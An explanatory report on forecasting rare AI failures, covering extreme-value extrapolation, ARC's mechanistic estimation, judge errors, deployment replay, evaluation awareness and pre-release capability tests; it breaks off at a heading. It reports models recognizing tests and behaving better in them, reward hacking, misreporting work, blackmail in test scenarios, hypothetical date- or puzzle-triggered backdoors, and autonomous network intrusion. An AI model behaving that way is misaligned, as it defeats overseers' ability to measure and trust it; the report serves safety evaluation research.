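A tester who has measured p(x) for a thousand prompts may want to know the worst of the next million. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast it, and they define three kinds of risk for n prompts x₁, …, xₙ drawn from a distribution D. The table applies these definitions to System A, whose failures are random, and System B, whose failures occur on only 1% of prompts.

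| Risk | Definition | System A, 1,000 prompts | System B, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest p(xᵢ) among the n prompts | 1% | 100% |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of prompts in D with p(x) above a threshold, here 50% | 0% | 1% |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)) | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

B's worst-query risk would be zero if none of the 1,000 prompts were dangerous, but the chance of that is about 1 in 23,000. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once. It is the relevant figure when one failure does all the harm. It can be very high even if the model doesn't fail often on any one prompt, as with System A.

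The forecast has five steps:

1. Draw m prompts from D and measure p(x) for each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share S of the m prompts that scored at least as high. With 1,000 prompts, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through the ten points.
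5. Follow the line to the score at which S = 1/n, and convert that score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel shape, ln S is close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel shape. If the scores do, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts rises tenfold.

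For example, suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that the top 1% have a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it falls to 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19. The forecast failure probability is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million. A test that took one answer from each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no failures.

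Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 requests for each. To save computing time, they mostly calculated the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer, instead of sampling answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

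Over a wider range of test sizes, that share was 72%. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

Less reassuringly, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (on a logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 for the baseline. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. A developer cannot know in advance which forecasts will be that far off.

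The new method outperformed the bell curve most on behaviour frequency, where it was typically off by a factor of six or seven and the bell curve by a factor of thousands. The gap was this large because a moderate error in the highest probabilities causes a huge error in the number of prompts that cross a threshold.

In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were typically within a factor of 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether that prompt would fail more than half the time. Keyword matching is crude, though, since it would count a refusal that warns against an ingredient by name as a failure.

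The method also applies to behaviour that nobody is trying to provoke. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, and forecast the highest probability that the model would choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But forecasts are most useful when no system prompt in the test has made the bad answer the more likely one. In those cases the method had a smaller advantage, with an average error of 14 points compared with 18 for the bell curve.

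The forecast works only if there are near-failures to extrapolate from. A test of 1,000 prompts on System C, which fails on only one prompt in a million, would almost certainly find a failure probability of zero for every prompt, leaving no line to fit. Testing a model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret password would give the same result.

Long forecasts are also very sensitive to the slope of the line. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and think that going to billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic. In the example above, the forecast for the worst of a billion prompts is about 45%. If the top 1% of prompts had a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, with the top 0.1% unchanged, the line would be flatter and the forecast would fall to 9%, even though the model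 had done worse in the test.

The researchers also assume that the test prompts and the prompts after release come from the same distribution. They suggest taking test prompts from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it. Choosing the distribution is a separate problem, and a forecast from the wrong one can be badly wrong even if the line fits the test data perfectly.

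Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using importance sampling to measure p(x) and then predicting the worst of a larger set of prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The researchers estimated F from about 2,300 paraphrased questions and successfully predicted the results for about 5,400 others. This is only weak evidence that long forecasts are accurate. The larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one, and because the researchers split the paraphrases at random, nearly every question had versions in both sets.

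"Worst-query risk" describes the worst of n prompts drawn from D, not the worst prompt anyone could write. A search for failures can try any prompt. The worst one it finds gives a lower bound on how bad the worst possible prompt is, but doesn't show how often such a prompt will turn up.

Forecasts are therefore better suited to people who care about expected use, especially if a single failure would do all the harm. They can also help with the worst plausible distribution when the plausible set is defined by a cap on how common any prompt can become. The worst case is then an average over the worst share of traffic, and a forecast can extrapolate that average to shares too small to sample.

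Forecasts can also help a tester choose how to search for failures. Jones and colleagues considered a tester choosing between a cheap model that writes many attacks and an expensive one that writes fewer but better ones. Their forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

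### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

Importance sampling and splitting still have to produce some failures, and sometimes nobody can find any. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash function scrambles a text into a string that looks random, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a chosen string. But the probability that the model outputs that string is easy to estimate. The hash has 256 binary digits, so if its output is effectively random, each string has a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

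The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an example. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared methods of doing this on tiny language models with one, two and four layers. The models always chose their most likely next token, so the only randomness was in the input. The researchers used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. For each kind, they picked 256 tokens that the model produced with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to the computing needed for about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost never have found a given token.

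They tried two forms of importance sampling. One calculated which input tokens pushed the model towards the target and made those tokens more common, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, favouring those on which the model came closer to producing the target.

The alternative was activation extrapolation, which needs no example of the target. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it chose a token, split each recording into two parts, and treated the parts as independent. They could then combine every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 recordings into about 4 billion artificial ones. They estimated the target's probability as the share of these that would have produced it. A simpler version fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

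Both forms of importance sampling performed best, followed by splitting and recombining. The bell curve did barely better than giving the same answer every time. The random walk did better on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. The results varied a lot between kinds of input, and a one-token behaviour is unrealistic because a developer could simply block the token. The Alignment Research Center is still more interested in activation extrapolation, because a method that doesn't need a failing input might work where a search can't.

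The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how knowledge of a model's structure could help. Suppose a program that detects catastrophes raises the alarm only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one alarm, but about 3 million runs would give a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities. (Three million runs would produce only about one example of each condition. A tester who wanted each probability to within 10% would need about 300 million.)

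The estimate of one in 10^18 assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the same unusual input triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. Engineers face this common-cause problem with backup pumps, but in this case testing would not reveal the mistake.

ARC hopes that such knowledge can always replace sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M(x) be a network's output on a random input x. If a tester averages 1/ε² sampled outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of M(x). According to the principle, every type of network has an estimation method that can do as well, if someone supplies a short explanation of the particular network's structure. The method must take no longer than the sampling would, up to a constant factor, and its error must satisfy

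average of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of M(x).

The explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, the full version of the principle gives the network a second input, chosen at random, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over that input's possible values.

The method must also be "mechanistic", meaning it works out the answer from the network's structure and never assumes that unseen inputs resemble the ones it has tried. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but 100 random inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate 1, whereas a mechanistic method would count those 100 inputs as exceptions and estimate almost 0 until it had an explanation for them. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so no one can yet fully prove or refute the principle.

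A method that only does as well as sampling would not make rare failures measurable. ARC expects that a method that never does worse than sampling would do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. This is still a hope, and the results so far are for much simpler cases.

The best result is for wide networks with random parameters, as networks have before training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output without running the network. They describe the random inputs by their averages, the correlations between pairs, and correlations among larger groups, then calculate how these figures change from layer to layer. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width,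 provided the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high.

On networks with four layers and a width of 256, the method also estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs. Sampling with the same amount of computing would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

The method gets worse as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it also often takes more wall-clock time, because nobody has optimized the code. The main obstacle to using the method on trained networks is that training creates complicated correlations among many parts of a network, and the method ignores most of these correlations. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with the Center to improve estimates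 for random networks, describes the same task for trained ones as "remarkably hard".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer admits that the group doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of turning structure into a usable explanation. He also says ARC is willing to learn about real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, by sampling them, because the training that may have made the model look safe has not shaped its users.

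The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so its total over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic method could always keep its own total finite, which would make it slightly faster than sampling. On December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is true for several problems but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. The matching sampling principle requires only that a mechanistic method match sampling, so the counterexample doesn't refute it. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

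If the approach did work on trained models, it could do something no sampling method can, which is to put an upper limit on the worst instance. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a distribution so broad that every possible input has some probability. If the average failure rate is R and a prompt x has a probability of at least w, then R is at least w × p(x), so

p(x) ≤ R/w.

If all 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens are equally likely, a tester who wants to show that none causes a failure more than 1% of the time must show that the overall failure rate R is at most 10⁻¹⁰². Multiplying small probabilities can give a bound that small, but the calculation would have to be equally accurate, and a single overlooked dependence between conditions would invalidate it.

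### When the judge fails more often than the model

All these methods need a judge, and the judge's mistakes matter more as real failures become rarer. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let α be the true failure rate, t the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is, on average,

tα + f(1 − α).

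Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the judge catches every failure, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. The measured rate is

0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999 ≈ 0.00101.

This is about a hundred times the true rate. It would have been nearly the same, at 0.001, if the system had never failed.

False alarms also affect the search for a worst case. The chance of at least one false alarm in N harmless outputs is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use for repeated attacks with f in place of the success probability. For 1,000 outputs this is

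1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A tester who reports the worst-scoring of 1,000 harmless outputs will therefore report a false failure 63% of the time. A search program that tries to maximize the judge's score is even more likely to do so, because it will select for the judge's mistakes as readily as for the model's.

In principle the tester can correct the measured rate by solving the formula for α:

α = (measured rate − f)/(t − f).

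This works well when failures are common, but when they are rare it requires an extremely precise value of f. To estimate a true rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10%, the tester has to know f to within about one in a million. If f is 0.1%, that takes about a billion hand-checked harmless outputs.

A judge's mistakes can also distort comparisons between systems, because their number or kind may differ from one system to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. They also cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. If two systems both fail once in 100,000 outputs, and the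 judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs from one and 0.2% from the other, the second will appear to fail about twice as often.

Importance sampling doesn't remove this error. Whichever unsafe version of the model the tester uses, the method gives, on average, the probability that the judge will flag the real model's output, so it reaches the same wrong number with fewer samples. The mechanistic approach has a similar limitation, because a result of 10⁻¹⁸ is the probability that the detector raises an alarm, not the probability of a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center expects a model smarter than its detector to find ways to fool it, and treats this as a separate problem.

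The figure of 0.1% for every output may be too pessimistic for refusals, which tend to be alike. If Angell and colleagues' estimate of five in a trillion is even roughly right, their judge almost never flags an ordinary refusal of that question. A judge may be wrong mainly about a few unusual kinds of answer, and a tester who identifies them can correct the judge.

People can also read everything the judge flags, as Hughes and colleagues did. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the same judge would flag about 1,010 of a million outputs, including 10 real failures. A small team could read all the flagged outputs in a few days. If the true rate is one in a billion, the team would have to read about a million flagged outputs to find one real failure.

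## Who chooses the inputs, and whether the plausible ones can be specified

Every estimate of a failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs the tester chose. How well a tester can choose that distribution depends on who or what will determine the inputs after release.

### Four sources of inputs

Most inputs come from ordinary users, who choose requests according to what they need, regardless of whether the system handles that kind of request badly. Their past requests are a good guide to their next ones, so the failure rate in expected use is the natural measure, at least where total harm is the sum of the harm from each failure. System B, which always fails on the 1% of prompts that are dangerous, has a failure rate of 1% on this measure.

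The mix of prompts also shifts as circumstances change. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) lists new applications, world events, new tools from other companies and the time of year among the causes. Nobody steers these changes towards failures, so there is no reason to expect B's dangerous prompts to make up all the traffic, but nobody can predict which way the mix will move. This is an argument for using the worst plausible distribution, chosen from a set whose size reflects how far the mix has moved in the past. If dangerous prompts could become ten times as common, B scores 10%.

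Attackers pick an input because it causes a failure, so its rarity in ordinary traffic offers no protection. The number of attempts they need is the best measure as long as each attacker has to find a working prompt alone. Once attackers can share one, the worst instance matters more, and B scores 100% on it.

The fourth source is the model itself. It doesn't write the inputs, but it affects which ones it fails on if it recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. If B's dangerous prompts never appeared in tests, every test would show a 0% failure rate for B. None of the four measures is reliable until testers have inputs that the model can't distinguish from real ones. If a model misbehaves only when one particular opportunity arises, testers need to measure the worst instance, because the model's average failure rate may be practically zero until then.

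### Replaying real conversations

To test a new model before its release, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model counts the failures, and the resulting rate is a forecast of the failure rate after release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of failure, such as writing forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. OpenAI fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real failure rates, although it had updated its software after the release. It made the forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight. The paper reports a median error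 of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

The researchers compared this with one of OpenAI's usual tests, made up of conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. In 13 cases, a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, while the difficult conversations did so in 7, about what chance would give. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result fits the view that a test made of hard cases is a poor guide to how often users will see a failure.

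The method did less well against a simple guess that failure rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that guess on only 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, and it was no better overall by the score the researchers had chosen in advance. Its advantage was clearer among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially, where it beat the guess on 8.

Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model does sums with its web browser and presents this as a search. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removes any change in the mix of conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, the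 largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in the mix of conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have affected the failure rates only modestly.

Forecasts from older conversations are less accurate. Those from the public WildChat collection, which dates from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked separately at six kinds of agent-related failure, such as misrepresenting how much work the model has completed. The forecast errors for these were about 37 times as large as for other kinds of failure. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations where an agent could fail in these ways.

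Replaying an agent's work is also harder than replaying a chat, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They then showed a third model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of past tool use, this rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

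OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. The same model also graded both the forecasts and the real traffic, so any failures it can't recognize are missing from both, and the forecast would look accurate despite omitting them.

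### When a model recognizes a test

Suppose a model's failure rate is a on inputs that it takes for tests and b on inputs that it takes for real use. Let u be the share of test inputs that it takes for tests, and v the share of real inputs that it wrongly takes for tests. If the two sets of inputs are otherwise alike, then

measured rate − true rate = (u − v) × (a − b).

Suppose a model never fails when it classifies an input as a test, and fails 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 99% of test inputs and mistakes 5% of real inputs for tests, its failure rate is 0.01% on the test and 0.95% in real use.

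The error disappears if either bracket is zero. Testers can make u equal to v by using inputs that look like real use. Developers can try to make a equal to b by training the model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

Williams and colleagues measured something close to u and v for GPT-5.2. They showed complete runs to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each run was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and for any reasoning about how people or programs were overseeing or grading it.

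| Inputs given to GPT-5.2 | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
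| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

With replayed conversations, u and v are nearly equal, so the test should be almost free of this error. With the conventional tests, they are about as far apart as they can be. The first column probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not be considering whether it is in one while it works. The second column may understate the problem, because a model can react to a test without writing that it has noticed one. GPT-5.2 is also several releases old, and newer models may be able to spot differences that it missed.

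Models' recognition of tests has grown quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that it rose from 2% early in a single OpenAI training run to 20.6% late in the run. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the American level within months. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said it was withholding the full results of one set of tests, which tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, murder and other crimes. The model often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so the company did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative.

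Anthropic reports that test recognition is significant in Claude Mythos 5 and that the model does not always say so, so the company also examines the model's internal activity. In its latest audit, a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped an actual choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The essay criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the choices better or worse. In the formula's terms, readers know that a and b differ, but not by how much or which is larger.

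In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how agents responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task, both in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models behaved worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

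An experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt an agent into cheating and added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two results may also be compatible, because a sentence about measuring "agent behaviour" hints at the objective, which is what mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment.

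A tester therefore can't correct for recognition by adding a fixed margin, because the error may go in either direction and seems to vary between models. Making the inputs realistic is safer, since it works whichever of a and b is larger. But real conversations contain few attacks and no situations that haven't occurred yet, so replaying them doesn't cover everything a developer needs to test.

### A red team as a distribution

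The usual way to prepare for attackers is to have a red team, made up of people or programs, attack the system before release and report any failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating the team as a process that draws inputs from a distribution D. The goal is then to estimate the probability that this process produces a failure, which is the average of p(x) over D. This probability can be above zero even if the team never finds a failure.

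Suppose a red team writes 10,000 attacks and none of them works. If each attack had a one in a million chance of success, the team had a 99% chance of finding nothing. Attackers who use the same methods 10 million times after release would then succeed about 10 times. The team's report would look the same for a system that these methods could never break.

ARC also wants to use this to expose a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Even a model that is extremely good at recognizing tests will occasionally mistake one for real use, so its failure probability under D should be higher than a harmless model's. A red team would almost certainly miss the difference, but ARC's mechanistic methods might detect it, if they ever work on trained models.

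For any of this to work, D must give some probability to the inputs that cause failures. Past traffic is the most realistic source of inputs, but it contains only what people have already sent. Testers can widen it by adding noise, or random changes, to the inputs. With enough noise, every possible input becomes equally likely, so D includes any that cause failures. ARC concedes that the failures found this way may be very unrealistic and have little in common with the ones that would occur in practice.

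Testers can also have another AI system rewrite ordinary inputs or invent attacks, as Kurakin and colleagues did with their teams of agents. Such a system turns random numbers into inputs, so it defines a distribution even though nobody could list everything it might write. The attacks are more realistic than random noise, but D is limited to what that system can produce.

Hilton, in *Low probability estimation*, shows how randomness could help against a model that recognizes tests. A model might behave well until the news articles it reads indicate that the year is 2032. Testers can change the dates on old articles, but the model would probably detect other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. Hilton suggests filling in those details at random, so that at least a few articles are convincing. If an article needs three details right to be convincing, and a random guess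 has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each, one article in a billion will get all three right. Testers could hardly write that many, but a method that found the model's checks for the three details could estimate the chance of passing them all by multiplying their probabilities, without needing a convincing article.

When a listener asked how testers would find a distribution that contains a trigger they hadn't thought of, Hilton offered only this kind of example and called it "the basic hope". ARC also admits in its written account that the approach will not catch every case. A model might predict that it will meet an input x that offers a good opportunity to do harm. If the testers don't know about x or can't produce it, they can't find out what the model would do with it. For example, x might contain the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts somebody will solve one day.

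The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants methods that accept a description of the inputs, such as "any text that contains the correct solution" to a puzzle, even if nobody can write such a text. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A description would help here only if the testers thought of that puzzle. For the general case, ARC hopes to build everything the model has learned about its future inputs into the estimate, but it does not yet have a method for this.

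One critic objected in 2026 that D disappears from ARC's mathematics. The matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that knowledge of a network's structure can replace sampling, assumes that all inputs are equally likely. A dangerous model could exploit any difference between tests and real use. For instance, if live tools sometimes take a minute to respond and test tools never do, the model could misbehave only after a slow response. A proof about uniformly random inputs would not protect against this.

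ARC's post partly answers this objection. A program can turn uniformly random numbers into structured inputs, such as pictures of animals, and the mathematics can treat that program as the first part of the network. In principle, assuming uniform inputs therefore doesn't exclude any distribution that a program can generate. The critic answers that this only moves the problem into the program, which seems right. Somebody still has to write a generator whose output resembles real use, including slow tools, and the mathematics can't establish whether it does. The objection therefore does little to undermine the theorem ARC hopes to prove, but it is a strong reason not to treat such a theorem as a guarantee about a released product.

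### What "plausible" can mean

A plausible set built from past traffic leaves out new uses, but if the set is wide enough to contain every attack, its worst case is again the worst single input.

Between these extremes, a tester can build a proposed set from data up to some past date and check whether it would have covered what happened next. Williams and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this check. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the change in conversations altered no failure rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so allowing for a threefold rise would have covered that change. The much larger errors on agent failures in WildChat suggest that the same allowance would have been far too small over two or three years in which people began to use models as agents. A set that is plausible for the next few months of an existing product can therefore be a poor guide to a new product.

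History is no help with inputs of a kind that nobody has seen, but a tester can reserve a share of future traffic for them. Let λ be that share and R the failure rate on familiar inputs. If the tester assumes that every unfamiliar input causes a failure, the overall rate is at most

(1 − λ) × R + λ.

Statisticians call this a contamination model. With λ at 1%, the limit is 1.99% for both System A and System B. With λ at 100%, it is 100%. Nobody has to describe the unfamiliar inputs, but the allowance for them is the same for every system, so it can't show which of two systems would handle them better. The tester also has to guess λ, though a developer can check that guess after release by measuring how much of the traffic is unlike anything in the test.

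For attackers, it makes more sense to specify what they can do than which inputs they might send. A tester can state the attacker's methods, skill and number of attempts, then estimate the chance of a failure under those conditions. A claim such as "an expert with access to the best public attack software has less than a 5% chance of success in 1,000 attempts" requires no list of plausible prompts. The claim becomes outdated when somebody invents a better method, so testers need to date it and retest regularly.

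If the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, the inputs also have to be plausible to the model. Testers can check this by comparing how often the model classifies test inputs and real inputs as tests, as Williams and colleagues did. The check covers only real inputs that the testers already have, so it can't reveal a model that would change its behavior only after an event that hasn't happened yet.

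These definitions are most useful when harm adds up across failures, because a small error in the set then causes only a small error in the expected harm. They are much less useful when one failure does all the harm. If a service with a billion queries a day allows for one unfamiliar input per million queries, and assumes each one causes a failure, it must assume 1,000 failures a day. A developer facing harm from a single failure needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on having foreseen the input, such as a fixed rule that stops the agent from taking the action.

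## What release decisions rely on now

Before releasing a powerful model, developers test how much damage it could do and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. People then judge whether the results are good enough, usually without a numerical limit. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a well-documented example because the company published its release rule and the results of many of its tests.

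### What the model can do

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars releasing any model with a High level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk. For a Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

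According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a few successes are enough, which makes it a worst-instance measure of capability.

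OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report of test results published with the model, describes how Astra spent 29 hours finding a way to take control of a web browser. Experts then noticed that the test version of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours.

Other capability tests keep the best of several attempts. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 9 of 10 long attack exercises at least once, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6. Their average success rates over all attempts were 59% and 27%. Counting exercises solved at least once is appropriate when an attacker can fail unnoticed and try again, but the average is a better measure when the first failure raises the alarm.

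A model that refuses to answer a test question may look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore also calculates its biology scores with every refusal counted as a correct answer. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% without this correction and 90% with it. The threshold was 80%, so the model exceeded it only with the correction. The corrected score is a cautious estimate, but it isn't a maximum, since better prompting or further training might draw out more ability.

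Governments also run capability tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), describes its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median of $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

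Even after 12 successes in 12 runs, the model could still fail in about one run in five on this network, by the exact version of the rule of three. That hardly matters if the question is whether the model can succeed at all. A bigger limitation is that all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they don't show how many other networks the model could compromise.

The test also left out much of what protects a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Turning the safeguards off was right for a capability test, but the result therefore can't show what a customer could do with the public version.

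These scores also depend on what counts as one attempt. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports results from an easier network, where the Institute gave each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and an earlier version in 3 of 10. Success was still rising at the budget limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised both scores. With only ten runs each, the difference between the two versions could easily be chance. Even at the lower rate of 30% per attempt, an attacker would have a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

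### How hard the safeguards are to break

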